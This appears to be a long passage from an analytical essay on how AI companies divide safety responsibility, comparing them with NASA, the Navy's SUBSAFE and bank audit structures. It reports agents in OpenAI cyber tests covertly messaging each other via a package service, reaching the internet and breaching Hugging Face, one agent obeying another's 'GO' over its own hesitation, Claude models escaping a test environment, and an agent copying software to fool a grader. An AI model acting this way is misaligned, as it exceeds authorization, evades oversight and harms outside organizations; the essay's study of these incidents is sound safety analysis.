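OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more directly about authority. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

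OpenAI's November account attributes the decision only to "we". Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he designated would have made it after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's committee could also have insisted on a delay. If the advisory group or the committee had to overcome managers who wanted to launch, this would be a good example of separate safety staff catching what line management would have accepted. If the researchers who built the model brought the test results forward and asked for more time, it would be better evidence that builders can own safety.

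The decision shows that an AI company's leaders will sometimes give up a launch date for safety, so line managers don't always put the schedule first. They had already paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. In September, after a model in training bypassed network restrictions, they stopped training and testing their most capable models for 11 days. Help Net Security also reports that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

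However, all of these decisions came within months of the Hugging Face break-in, when customers, politicians and competitors were watching. NASA also tightened its controls after each lost shuttle and relaxed them as the memory faded. A better test of OpenAI's arrangement would be how its managers respond to a similar result after two years without an incident.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

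In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators are often called "embedded", but unlike the embedded specialists at Microsoft or Meta, they work for other organizations and don't report to a product manager.

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment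 tests.

Goodfire's role is the least like a reviewer's. Its researchers will help to find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, and their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Both they and the researchers they work with may learn a great deal about the models this way. But Goodfire's researchers could also find it awkward to criticize a model they had helped to fix.

The assessors have much less access than an employee. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff the assessors may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded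 the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Direct contact between engineers and assessors matters because the most useful information may be in a casual remark. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing mostly wrote to one another, and a reviewer who saw only the official briefings would have missed their concerns. An engineer who has to go through the company to reach an assessor might decide a vague worry isn't worth the trouble. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of assessment doesn't yet have established standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

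Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for also approving, in many cases, the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the published terms support much of its complaint. The article also gives a reason to see the program as progress. Apollo's four months is a large improvement on the total of six days that outside researchers had on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, when they had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that often got things wrong.

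The assessors' main power is to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's original promise.

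Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its Risk Reports. The company must get a full review if a report covers a model that can greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic has less control over who reviews it than OpenAI does under its arrangement. But reviewers who start from a finished report may see less of the daily work than people who spend four months on site.

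Outside evaluators would probably weaken engineers' ownership of safety less than a permanent internal department, because they are few, they look at selected questions, and they don't take over the engineers' own tests. An evaluator with a strong reputation might be an exception, because engineers could assume that somebody very good had already looked for the problem.

### What laws and agreements require

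The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to prescribing a division of safety work. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with European law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Companies that sign the Code agree to allocate four responsibilities for severe risks. Someone must own the risk, which means managing it, and someone must support and monitor that work. Another person or body oversees the whole process, and another provides assurance, an independent check that the process is adequate. The Code describes an allocation that a company can adopt to be presumed compliant. Under that allocation, the head of research or of product would own the risk from the biology model. A chief risk officer or similar executive, who could not also run research or product development, would support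 and monitor the work. A board committee would oversee them, and an internal or external auditor would provide the assurance.

This is essentially the banks' three lines of defence with a board on top. It also addresses a common worry about separate safety staff by making the people who run research and products responsible for the risk, so they can't hand it to the risk officer. It is unclear whether an engineer several levels below the head of research feels any of that responsibility, as it was with NASA's program managers.

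OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code and California's law on advanced AI. It assigns legal responsibility to one OpenAI company for the United States and to an Irish one for the European Union, and the Irish company's board oversees severe risks for European purposes. For more detail on who decides what, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. Neither document names a head of research who owns the risk or a risk officer who must stay out of research. OpenAI may have made those assignments in documents it hasn't published, and the Code lets it choose a different structure.

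California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It lets each company choose who decides on a release. The employee protections may do more for engineers' ownership of safety than the published framework, since an engineer who feels responsible for a model needs somewhere to take her concerns if her manager ignores them. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which add a check on developers without changing who makes the release decision.

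The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of how it keeps the agreement. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but if that procedure lets the chief executive release a model against the safety group's advice, such a release would pass the audit.

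## Do AI engineers leave safety to others when a dedicated team exists?

We can't learn how responsible engineers feel from their company's policies. Interviews are better evidence, and since about 2019 researchers have been interviewing people who build AI products. Most of these studies concern what companies call ethics or responsible AI, which covers problems such as biased decisions and privacy breaches more than models that break into other companies' computers. The interviewers mostly wanted to know how this work gets done, and did not set out to compare engineers with a dedicated safety team to engineers without one.

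### People hired to own ethics

After scandals such as the role of the data firm Cambridge Analytica in the 2016 American election, large technology companies began hiring people to look after ethics. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) call these people "ethics owners". The researchers interviewed 17 people who held such a role or had made ethics their personal mission, and also did fieldwork. All 17 had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California.

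In these companies, the "owner" of a project oversees it across departments but usually isn't solely responsible for it. Hiring an ethics owner therefore need not relieve anyone else of responsibility. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, people discussed how to include a measure of ethics in employees' annual reviews. One ethics owner said that colleagues earned rewards for revenue, launches and clicks. The ethics owners were trying to make engineers take more responsibility, and the reward system that hindered them would have existed without them.

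One person's account comes closer to describing diluted ownership. He said that as companies mature and begin to take ethics seriously, responsibility moves from engineering managers who act "for the right reasons" to boards, senior executives and lawyers who worry about liability. That would be a loss of ownership near the product, but he attributed it to companies maturing and facing legal risk, and didn't blame the ethics owners. An engineer in the same study thought most people in the industry "are not yet moved by ethics", and if she was right, many of them had little ownership to lose.

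*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a later qualitative study of ethics workers, found that companies often announced ethical policies without fully carrying them out. The ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on charm and influence, and they took personal risks when they pushed for change. An engineer who knew this would have had little reason to count on them to catch a serious problem. She might still have felt reassured that the company employed them, much as British bankers could be reassured by a risk department that couldn't stop a loan.

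### Responsible for one component

Engineers may also leave safety to others because they work on a small part of a large system. In 2023, Widder and Nafus reported on interviews with engineers who worked with AI systems assembled from many components. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their work, people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm that arises elsewhere.

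An engineer who maintains the service from which AI models download software packages might focus on making downloads fast and reliable, and think that the people who trained a model are responsible for what it does with a package. Those people may assume that somebody else keeps the network secure. They can all do their own jobs conscientiously while nobody asks whether a model could use the download service to get out onto the internet.

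AI engineers can leave safety to others even in a company that has never had a safety team, because dividing up the technical work is enough to cause it. So when an engineer says a danger isn't her department, we can't assume that having a safety team made her think so. A dedicated team may make her more comfortable with that attitude, though, because she can say whose job it is to handle the danger.

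*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, accountability can become so diluted that no one has to answer for the harm. Engineers in such a company can still feel responsible for a danger, as some did for Columbia's wing.

### Awareness and specialist jobs grew together

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies, from 2019 to August 2025, of people who develop AI in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants.

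In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see problems such as unfairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. When anyone tested a model for fairness, it was usually because of a public scandal or because one employee cared about the subject. Studies from about 2023 onward describe more specialist jobs and more routine testing. Over the same period, awareness rose even among people who had no formal responsibility for this work. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

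Awareness among other staff rose as specialist jobs multiplied, which suggests that specialists don't generally make everyone else stop caring. However, laws and company policies changed over the same years, and Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners often attributed their awareness to European data protection law. Awareness might have risen even faster without the specialists.

Awareness is also a weak form of ownership, because an engineer can know that safety matters a great deal and still believe that the safety team should handle it. A new safety team could even raise awareness while lowering engineers' sense of responsibility, by reminding them of the danger and telling them who deals with it.

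The review found less progress on knowledge and effort. More than 120 of the papers reported that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. Some data scientists, for example, didn't understand the charts meant to explain a model's behaviour but trusted them anyway, and used them to explain away suspicious results. A similar number of papers reported that companies gave the work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Engineers had little time for fairness tests because their managers wanted them to work on the main model, and some people avoided responsible AI jobs because these came with so few resources.

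Small companies offer a rough comparison, since they are less likely to have a dedicated team. According to the review, startups find it harder than large companies to support the work such a team would do. In one of the studies, people at small firms agreed that they ought to check their models for bias but had little room to do so while the firm was struggling to survive. Lack of money may explain this entirely, but the finding doesn't support the idea that engineers will take up the work themselves when a company has no specialists.

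These studies rely mainly on what people told researchers, and only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Staff at companies that have published a responsible AI policy also have a reason to sound concerned. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI staff, although the review's findings are unflattering to the industry.

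Researchers don't seem to have published a comparable study of engineers inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The most detailed recent evidence about those companies is what they disclosed after their models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face began during tests of how well OpenAI's agents could attack computers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared service for software packages to leave one another messages and to get online.

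OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions on which staff saw part of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
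| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Responders began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first of these observations. When OpenAI's staff dealt with the compromised package service on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

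OpenAI describes the people who saw the board in May only as "an internal team". They may have assumed that security staff would deal with it, which would be a clear case of leaving safety to others. Or they may have raised the alarm and got nowhere, or regarded the agents' behaviour as an odd but harmless trick. To know which, we would need to find out whom they told and what they expected to happen next.

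Some communication among the responders also failed. Those who investigated the June alert knew about the message board but the leaders of the July response didn't, and more concern among ordinary engineers would not have fixed that.

OpenAI's explanation is partly that the behaviour didn't fit the usual categories. A security specialist who finds a compromised server will naturally repair it. An alignment researcher might have been more disturbed to learn that agents were cooperating without permission. OpenAI now says that such incidents can require alignment, safety and security specialists, as well as the people who run the later stages of training. Separating specialists from one another can therefore be as harmful as separating them from engineers.

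In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or let it restart. Presumably the old rules weren't clear enough. An engineer who feels fully responsible for a test may still hesitate to stop it if she doesn't know whether she is allowed to.

OpenAI runs these safety tests to find out how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs before release. It had switched off some safeguards so that they wouldn't hide the models' abilities. Some of the people who overlooked the danger may therefore have been safety specialists. A safety team can assume that someone else has made its work safe as easily as a product team can.

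OpenAI also learned of the incident through dedicated staff and their tools. Cybersecurity monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests the same day. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Engineers with a stronger sense of ownership might have asked for the monitor, or a central authority might have required it.

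Almost everything we know about who was responsible comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside their scope. Lawyers helped OpenAI respond to the incident, and a company in that position has reason to describe its mistakes carefully. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its post from the same day says they "should" have.

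### Anthropic's tests in someone else's environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude models had got out of a third party's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

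IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that the earliest cases dated from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic found them. Two of the three breached organizations hadn't noticed either.

Using an outside supplier's test environment creates another opportunity to leave safety to someone else. The developer may trust the supplier to seal the environment off from the internet, while the supplier expects the developer to watch the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that when several organizations contribute to an AI system, each can plausibly blame the others, so the harm is treated as "nobody's fault".

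Anthropic said many factors had contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to blameless reviews, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing individuals. That may encourage staff to report problems. But the statement is about repairs after the event, so we can learn little from it about who felt responsible for the test environment in April.

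The delay also doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers were careless. Only about one run in 23,500 was affected, so an engineer who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one. Finding them took a systematic search, and a fairer criticism is that nobody did one until another company had a public disaster.

Both companies had dedicated safety staff, so their incidents can't show whether engineers would have been more careful without such staff. An AI company could test this more easily than NASA could, because it sets up so many tests. It could randomly choose half of its new test set-ups, tell the engineers in advance that a security team would check those, and have someone count the mistakes in both halves before any checking began. If the engineers made more mistakes when they expected a check, that would be good evidence that a dedicated team weakens their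 ownership of safety.

### The comparison with bridges

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that safety should be part of what people mean by building AI. He points out that civil engineers don't treat bridges that stay up as a special kind of bridge. Making sure a bridge stays up is part of designing it, so a team that left this to another department would not have completed the design.

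An example from OpenAI's training shows why this view is attractive. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a piece of software had got hold of the original and copied it. The automatic grader rewarded the agent, which made similar cheating more likely in future. Whoever set up the exercise was deciding what behaviour the model would learn, whether or not they considered it safety work. OpenAI now wants graders to assess how a model completed a task, and to reward it for stopping safely when a task is impossible. On Russell's view, a competently designed grader should do this anyway.

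The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack had a similar flaw. They included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Checking whether a task can be solved is part of ordinary engineering care, although METR notes that this isn't always easy with these tasks.

One reply is that bridge builders know what they have to achieve. They can calculate loads, look up the strength of steel and follow a code that sets the safety margin. The tank's designer had a margin of 1.5 to meet. AI developers have no comparable figure for how often a model may exceed its instructions, and no agreed way to measure this across everything a model might do. More than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe guidance, processes or tools too abstract or general for practical development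 work. An engineer told to take ownership of safety would first have to work out what safety requires, probably while her manager waited for the model.

This reply is right about some of the work, but it doesn't excuse everything that went wrong in July. OpenAI had designed the package service so that many research jobs shared the same login. Security engineers have long tried to give each program only the access it needs, and OpenAI lists this principle among the fundamentals that remain vital. The engineers who build such a service can take full responsibility for that requirement, as a bridge designer does for a load calculation. But researchers are still working out how to train a model not to adopt a harmful goal from another model, and telling every engineer to take responsibility for that problem won't produce a method.

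An independent engineer commonly checks the design of a major bridge, so its safety doesn't depend only on the designer's conscience. Russell's comparison with bridge building is therefore a good argument against leaving all safety work to a separate department, but not against giving outsiders the power to reject a design.

### How AI differs from spacecraft

At NASA, critics feared that designers would forget how to analyse hazards if a safety department did it for years. Many AI engineers never learned how to do the equivalent work, because specialists are still inventing it. Closing a dedicated team would not teach engineers how to do this work, and might stop anyone from developing it.

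The greater danger at an AI company is that new methods stay with the people who invented them. OpenAI's monitoring software, for example, worked well in retrospective trials but hadn't been used in the tests where it was needed. Deng and colleagues describe a more hopeful pattern in which people learn about responsible AI on the job from mentors and coworkers. A dedicated team could increase engineers' ownership of safety by teaching this way, but could make them dependent if it keeps its tools to itself.

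Engineers at AI companies may also move between safety and other work more easily than spacecraft engineers did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, and Anthropic did much the same with some product engineers. Someone who returns to her old team after a year brings back what she has learned, so she is less likely to see safety as an unfamiliar specialty. But if people move often, nobody may be left who remembers why a test environment was set up a certain way. NASA had a similar problem when the Crater analysis moved to Houston and most of the experienced engineers stayed behind.

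Feedback also came more slowly at Anthropic than in the shuttle program. When a shuttle was lost, everyone who had worked on it knew within minutes, whereas Anthropic's staff learned what their models had done only by searching old records. It is hard to feel responsible for damage you don't know about, and an engineer who never heard of any could go on thinking her tests were safe.

The largest difference may be that AI models now do much of the engineering. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026. If people still wrote as much as they used to, they would be responsible for at least five times as much code as before. The figure is Anthropic's own, and some of the code is presumably simple, but an engineer probably could not know all of it as well as she knew the code she used to write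 herself.

When a model writes the code, the engineer becomes the reviewer. In the experiments on shared checking, mainly the second person took less care, especially when the first was reliable. So engineers who review a model's code could take less ownership of safety even in a company with no safety department.

Models can also, in effect, pass responsibility to one another, whether or not they feel responsible for anything. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and carried on, although no person had approved anything. Other agents refused to take part. The engineer who started the test could have written careful instructions for each agent and still not have foreseen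 that they would take orders from one another.

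## How can an organization have independent authority and engineers who own safety?

After the Columbia accident, congressional staff reviewing NASA's plans for its safety office asked David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, how to design a safety organization. Woods (2012) recalls in *How to design a safety organization* that the question surprised him, although he had already advised the Columbia board, and that he started by asking why the job is so hard.

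His answer was the problem of "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water when they question whether work is safe, which holds up production. Their gun is empty because they have little to offer when line managers then ask how to reduce the danger and still meet their deadline. Managers listen to them for a while after an accident but leave them out of decisions as the memory fades. In the tank case, a safety officer who can only repeat that 1.4 is less than 1.5 doesn't help the program manager, but one who can pay for extra tests, or who knows another program with a suitable spare tank, offers a way forward.

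### Requirements that conflict

Woods concluded that a safety organization must be independent, involved, informed and informative. Independent staff can challenge what senior managers assume about risk. Involved staff take part in some everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and deciding what counts as an anomaly. They are informed if they actively find out how people really do the work, and informative if they use that knowledge to show where the organization should change or spend money.

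Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict. Managers may stop inviting a safety officer to meetings if she keeps questioning their plans, leaving her uninformed. If she attends every meeting, she is well informed but may come to share the managers' assumptions. Woods expects senior managers to try to dominate the safety organization sometimes, so he wants its money to come from outside headquarters and people outside the normal chain of command to choose its leaders and hold them to account. This goes further than the Columbia board's proposal that NASA headquarters fund the technical authority, but Woods doesn't say who else would pay.

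He also wants safety staff to control enough money to help line managers, for example by paying for training in how to respond to anomalies. This may be the part of his proposal that most helps engineers own safety, because when the safety department pays for an extra test, the designer still has to do the work and learn from the result.

Woods supports his four requirements with accident reports, research on how people notice problems, and an analogy to shared natural resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a fishery or irrigation water don't inevitably ruin it, and that several bodies with overlapping authority can manage it well without one commanding the others. Woods suggests that managers under pressure use up safety margins much as fishermen use up fish. But a safety margin can shrink for years without anyone noticing, whereas fishermen can see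 their catches shrink. Woods also doesn't compare organizations that meet his requirements with ones that don't.

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld similarly conclude that the safety function needs a direct link to decision-makers, independence from project management but not from engineering, and direct communication with most parts of the organization.

A 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, shows why workers need a way to report safety concerns. An aircraft took off from the wrong runway during construction that had changed the taxi routes. According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), some maintenance workers had also found the routes confusing and worried about an accident, but they didn't know how to reach anyone who could act. They already felt responsible enough to worry, and they still wouldn't have known whom to contact if they had felt more ownership of safety.

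Leveson also warns against making safety everyone's responsibility without putting anyone in charge of it. The builders of early American ballistic missiles did this in the 1950s because they considered safety so important. Many incidents followed, particularly at the interfaces between subsystems, and the builders learned that somebody had to lead the safety work. But she thinks a safety group isolated from design decisions fails too. One of her remedies is a working group in which the safety leads of each contractor and government office meet regularly, coordinate the work in their own organizations and report to an independent review board. These leads stay close to the engineers but can raise a problem above the project manager.

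### How the submarine program does it

Leveson's main example of success is SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. Its program managers can choose only among designs that the technical authority has approved. The engineers who check compliance can challenge both the managers and the technical authority.

The builders must prove that their work meets the requirements with "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. Without this evidence, even a perfect weld doesn't count towards certification. Many of the shuttle's hazard reports had a much weaker basis. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld note that the reports contained phrases such as "believed" and "based on experience from previous flights".

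SUBSAFE's audits also keep auditors close to the work. A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, about 80 percent of them from other facilities in the program. They know the job, will face audits themselves, and take what they learn back to their own facilities. Since 1986, when the Navy decided that it had become complacent, auditors have examined headquarters as well as individual ships.

The Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. When Leveson wrote, it had never lost one with a SUBSAFE certificate. Losses had already become less common before SUBSAFE, with three between 1945 and 1963. At that lower rate, the Navy would have lost seven or eight more by 2010. It lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, whose required SUBSAFE inspections it had put off. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but submarines and their equipment also improved,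 and SUBSAFE includes yearly training and strict control of materials. We can't tell from this record how much the division of authority contributed.

### Proposals for AI companies

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the banks' three lines of defence to AI companies. It gives the first responsibility for managing a risk to the people who lead individual research projects or products, and responsibility then rises to executives such as the chief scientific officer. The other two lines work much as they do in a bank, with internal auditors reporting to the board.

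This puts ownership closer to the engineers than the European code does, because a research lead probably knows everyone who trained the model. But it depends on information passing from one line to another. Schuett acknowledges the criticism that risk specialists may see only what the first line chooses to show them, and that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

He found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. The audits may have made the units safer, or they may only have reassured the managers, as critics of extra checks fear.

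Under the proposal in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), a chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that account. The auditors might ask why the company skipped a certain test, or whether researchers eager to release a model had explained away a bad result. They could also receive complaints from staff who fear their managers.

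The people who build the model still test it, so this arrangement should do little harm to their ownership of safety. But auditors can't refuse a release. If they told the board about a problem, the board would still have to act to stop the release. Schuett also warns that senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent.

### Which jobs to move

Of the four safety jobs, setting requirements and granting waivers is probably the least risky to move out of line management. Builders should help write the requirements because they know best what is achievable, but a manager with a launch date has a reason to weaken the requirements. Leveson points out that the shuttle program's standard required a hazard to be reviewed again only when the design changed, so repeated foam losses didn't trigger a review. If people outside line management have the final say,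 the engineers still do the tests and calculations.

Moving hazard analysis to an independent group is riskier, because designers learn from it how their own parts fail. Outsiders are most useful at the interfaces between parts, so specialists could analyse the whole system and teach designers to analyse their own parts. The specialists would have to deliver their results while the design is still easy to change.

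There are good reasons for both builders and outsiders to check compliance. Builders who check their own work find faults early, when they are cheap to fix, and outsiders have less reason to overlook a fault that would delay the launch. The outsiders may become less careful if the builders are usually right. They can guard against this by making their own measurements before they see the builders' results, or by examining a random sample thoroughly instead of looking quickly at everything.

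It makes sense to let either an engineer or an independent authority stop work, because a needless pause usually does less harm than an accident. The engineer at the controls may see the danger first, and an outsider may be more willing to stop a project that is late. It also makes sense to require the independent authority's agreement before work restarts, because there is time to consult people and the pressure to resume is already growing. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July 2026, the leaders of the response did not yet understand how the agents were communicating. An independent authority that had to agree to the restart might have asked about this first.

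### A model that narrowly fails

In an imaginary case, a company has built an AI agent that does office work on customers' computers. The company's limit is that the agent may exceed its instructions in at most 20 of 20,000 test tasks. The agent does so in 26, mostly by using a colleague's password when its own has expired. The release is two weeks away. The result is hard to interpret, because an agent whose true rate was exactly at the limit would exceed its instructions in 26 or more tasks about 11 percent of the time by chance.

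Suppose first that the head of product decides. She can ask the engineers who know the agent to look at the 26 failures that afternoon, and they have no safety department to leave the problem to. But the easiest response is to run the test again. If the agent's true failure rate is 26 in 20,000, it will still pass a fresh test about one time in seven, and more likely than not it will pass at least one of five. Everybody involved could honestly believe that the first result was bad luck. The head of product could also raise the limit to 30, and the next team would treat 30 as normal.

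A separate safety team that only advises would run the test, report the 26 failures and recommend a delay, which would make the bad result harder to hide. If the head of product nearly always followed its advice, this might work almost as well as a veto. But builders who leave testing to the safety team may first hear about the password problem two weeks before release, when it is hard to fix. If the head of product overrules the team, the board and customers may still be reassured because safety experts examined the agent. After she has overruled it several times, the team may start recommending only what it expects her to accept.

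A safety committee's advice also depends on who chairs it. In *Safety Independence*, Ambrose (2006) argued that an airline's chief executive should not, because staff may hesitate to raise concerns that conflict with the company's other aims. Ambrose, who led an association of European airlines, wanted the chair to be an experienced outsider who didn't rely on the airline for income, with the chief executive as an ordinary member. This is an opinion piece without evidence from airlines that tried the arrangement. An outsider concerned mainly with his own reputation might be too cautious, since an accident would hurt it more than a delay would. But the change is easy to make and doesn't affect the engineers' work.

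The company could instead require the builders to argue that the agent is safe, and let only an independent authority grant a waiver. The builders would run the test themselves and have to explain the failures. Suppose they find that 18 of the 26 failures involve passwords. They block the agent from using any password that its user didn't supply, and expect about 8 failures in the next test. The authority's staff check that estimate on tasks the builders haven't seen. If the block would take six weeks to build, the builders could ask for a waiver to release the agent to 200 customers with password access switched off. If the authority refused, the head of product could appeal to the board, but could not approve the waiver herself.

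The authority could also list in advance a few kinds of limited release that it would accept, as SUBSAFE's technical authority does with designs. The head of product would then have options besides fully releasing the agent or waiting, which helps with Woods's "empty gun" problem.

This design keeps the most instructive work with the builders and moves only the decision in which their manager has a conflict of interest. For a narrow failure it seems the best of the three, but it can go wrong too:

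- The builders may put their effort into a persuasive document, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. The authority should ask for evidence it can verify, including what the builders did to try to make the agent fail.
- The authority may know too little to question the builders, or trust them so much that it stops checking.
- If the authority refuses too many requests, product managers might call a release a "preview" to avoid asking.
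- The builders may treat a waiver as proof that the agent is safe. The company could make waivers expire after 90 days and keep a named builder answerable for the remaining risk, much as a British duty holder is.

### Signs that a design is failing

A company could check its own records for signs that engineers' ownership of safety has weakened, or that the safety authority has been captured, meaning that the people it oversees have gained control over its decisions.

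| Sign | What would be worrying | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds hazards first | Builders find a falling share | The safety team has improved |
| When hazards come to light | More appear after builders submit their work | The product has become harder to test |
| How many submissions reviewers return | The share rises | Reviewers have become stricter |
| Who pays and promotes safety staff | The program they oversee does | A small company may have nobody else |
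| How often a refusal stands | Managers reverse most refusals | The refusals were poorly argued |
| How old the waivers are | Nobody has reviewed them for years | Nothing relevant has changed |
| When staff close a hazard | They close it before anyone carries out the fix | The fix is already under way |

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld found one sign of capture in the shuttle program's own rules, which let staff close a hazard once they had planned a fix. The slow takeover of the shuttle's safety review panel suggests another, the ratio of program representatives to safety engineers on a panel.

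The builders' share of the hazards found can fall even when they find as many as before. Suppose builders found 60 hazards last year and the safety team found 20. This year the builders find 60 again and the safety team finds 40, so the builders' share falls from 75 to 60 percent. If the product contains as many hazards as before, the safety team has become better at its job. If it contains more, the builders may be falling behind. To tell the difference, the company could have the same outside inspectors examine a random sample of submitted work each year, by the same method, before the safety team sees it.

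Refusals are just as ambiguous. An authority that never refuses a request may be captured, or the builders may have learned to bring only good requests. The company could ask outside experts to decide some old requests again without telling them the original rulings. If the experts refused many requests that the authority had granted, that would be a strong sign that the authority was captured or had too little expertise.

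People also change what they report when they know someone is counting. Many workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, entered false data in its safety reporting system. According to the investigation that Leveson quotes, this gave the company a distorted picture of safety on the rig. If an AI company paid engineers a bonus for finding hazards before the safety team did, some would probably report trivial ones. The company would do better to use the figures to decide where to look more closely.

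### Delay, scarce experts and disputes

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An authority that took two weeks to review each one would use about 13 percent of that time. Schuett gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released after six months of safety work. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the company's methods, and that fixing these could have delayed the release by weeks or months.

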